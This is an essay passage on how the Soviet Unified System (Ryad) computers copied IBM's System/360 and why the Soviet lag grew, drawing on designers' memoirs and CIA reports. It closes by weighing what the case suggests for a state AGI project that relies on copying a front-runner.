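Soviet engineers designed their own electronics but gave their computers the same instructions and data formats as IBM's, so that IBM programs would run. In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary design, rejects the charge of "direct copying" for this reason. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that IBM's technical documents, both public and proprietary, had helped the designers more than its machines did.

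By Goodman's account, the Soviet bloc could now borrow programs on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of working years. From 1973 Soviet users got operating systems that could run several programs at once and compile programs written in languages such as Fortran and Cobol. Compatibility was uneven. The CIA reported that an unmodified IBM operating system ran on the East German model, while Hungarians failed to run an IBM program on a Soviet one. Production also grew. Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* counts 16,919 Soviet and Bulgarian machines in the new family, compared with 3,906 of the Minsk computers, the most common earlier type.

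| | Atomic bomb | System/360 |
|---|---|---|
| American original | 1945 | 1965 |
| Soviet copy | 1949 | 1972 |
| Time between them | 4 years | 7 years |
| American successor when the copy appeared | better bombs, but the old one still worked | System/370, already on sale |
| What the state needed | a few bombs | thousands of machines, with repairs and training |

The lag then grew. The CIA put it at about seven years in the mid-1970s and forecast that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have machines like those the West had in the early 1970s, a lag of about fifteen years. IBM and its competitors were using a new kind of dense chip by 1984. The first Soviet computer in the family to use such chips appeared in 1988, but the factory assigned to produce it refused, saying it lacked money and equipment.

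### Did copying cause the lag?

The gap was already growing before the government chose IBM. In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) use declassified archives to show that the leadership acknowledged this in 1967. They still criticize the choice, which they blame on the narrow interests of separate departments and a failure to recognize how important computers were. They also say the authorities ignored alternatives that leading scientists proposed.

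The participants defend the decision. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, Levin argues that nobody in the country was seriously attempting comparable system software. He also plays down the quarrel over Rameev's proposal, saying that the British and German computers were very similar to IBM's. Przhijalkovskiy, another of the chief designers, blames the later lag on missing chips and fights between ministries. In 1985, for example, a minister split the department developing chips for the new computers from the institute that designed the computers.

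Both men had their own work to defend, but outsiders mostly agree with them about the causes. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* blames poor components and tools, and says the bureaucracy was unlikely to correct the problems. Goodman puts more weight on the economy. Soviet factories earned rewards mainly by meeting quotas for processors, so they neglected printers, storage and repairs. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. One institute in Uzbekistan ran its computer for three hours a day instead of fifteen, in a room without air conditioning. Some managers also had reason to avoid computers, because accurate records would have exposed the unofficial deals that kept their factories going. American manufacturers, by contrast, had to satisfy customers, whose complaints and requests led to many improvements.

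Japan is the best evidence that copying was not the main cause of the lag. Goodman considers Japanese companies the most successful imitators of IBM, and they became serious competitors. But copying did set a minimum for the lag, because a country that takes seven years to copy each generation stays at least seven years behind, and falls further back if the next generation is harder to copy. It is impossible to know whether an original Soviet design would have done better. It would have started with very little software and depended on the same chip factories.

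### How far the computers fit

The Soviet computer industry most resembles a state AGI project that serves officials instead of customers and can't buy the best chips. It is much less like China's AI companies today, which compete for users, read and publish research, and are months behind the leaders. They can also copy faster than Soviet engineers could. Ryad's designers spent years rebuilding a machine they could not buy in quantity, while a thief can copy a model's weights exactly in hours.

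A coercive state might also care less about the lag than a company would. *Soviet Computer Technology* concludes that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects, but not for everyone else. A ruler who wanted one AGI for the state's own use could accept poor service for the public. But priority did not always make up for weak computers. Goodman describes the prestigious Soviet space program as running on "a computing shoestring" and gives this as one reason the Americans overtook it.

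Combining military and civilian needs also caused problems. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's review, Przhijalkovskiy complains that Defence Ministry supervision made the computers heavier, slower to develop and more expensive, although the ministry bought no more than 20 percent of them. Levin thinks the policy worked, because military standards improved reliability. Both may be right, since the army got sturdy machines while civilian users had to accept the added expense and delay. A state AGI project that had to satisfy the security services first could cause similar problems for hospitals and factories.

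The bomb remains the better precedent if AGI is a fixed goal that is worth reaching even four years late. If the front-runner's systems keep improving after AGI, and each advance matters as much as the last, a state that relies on copying could end up like the Soviet computer industry, with a working copy of something its rival had already replaced.
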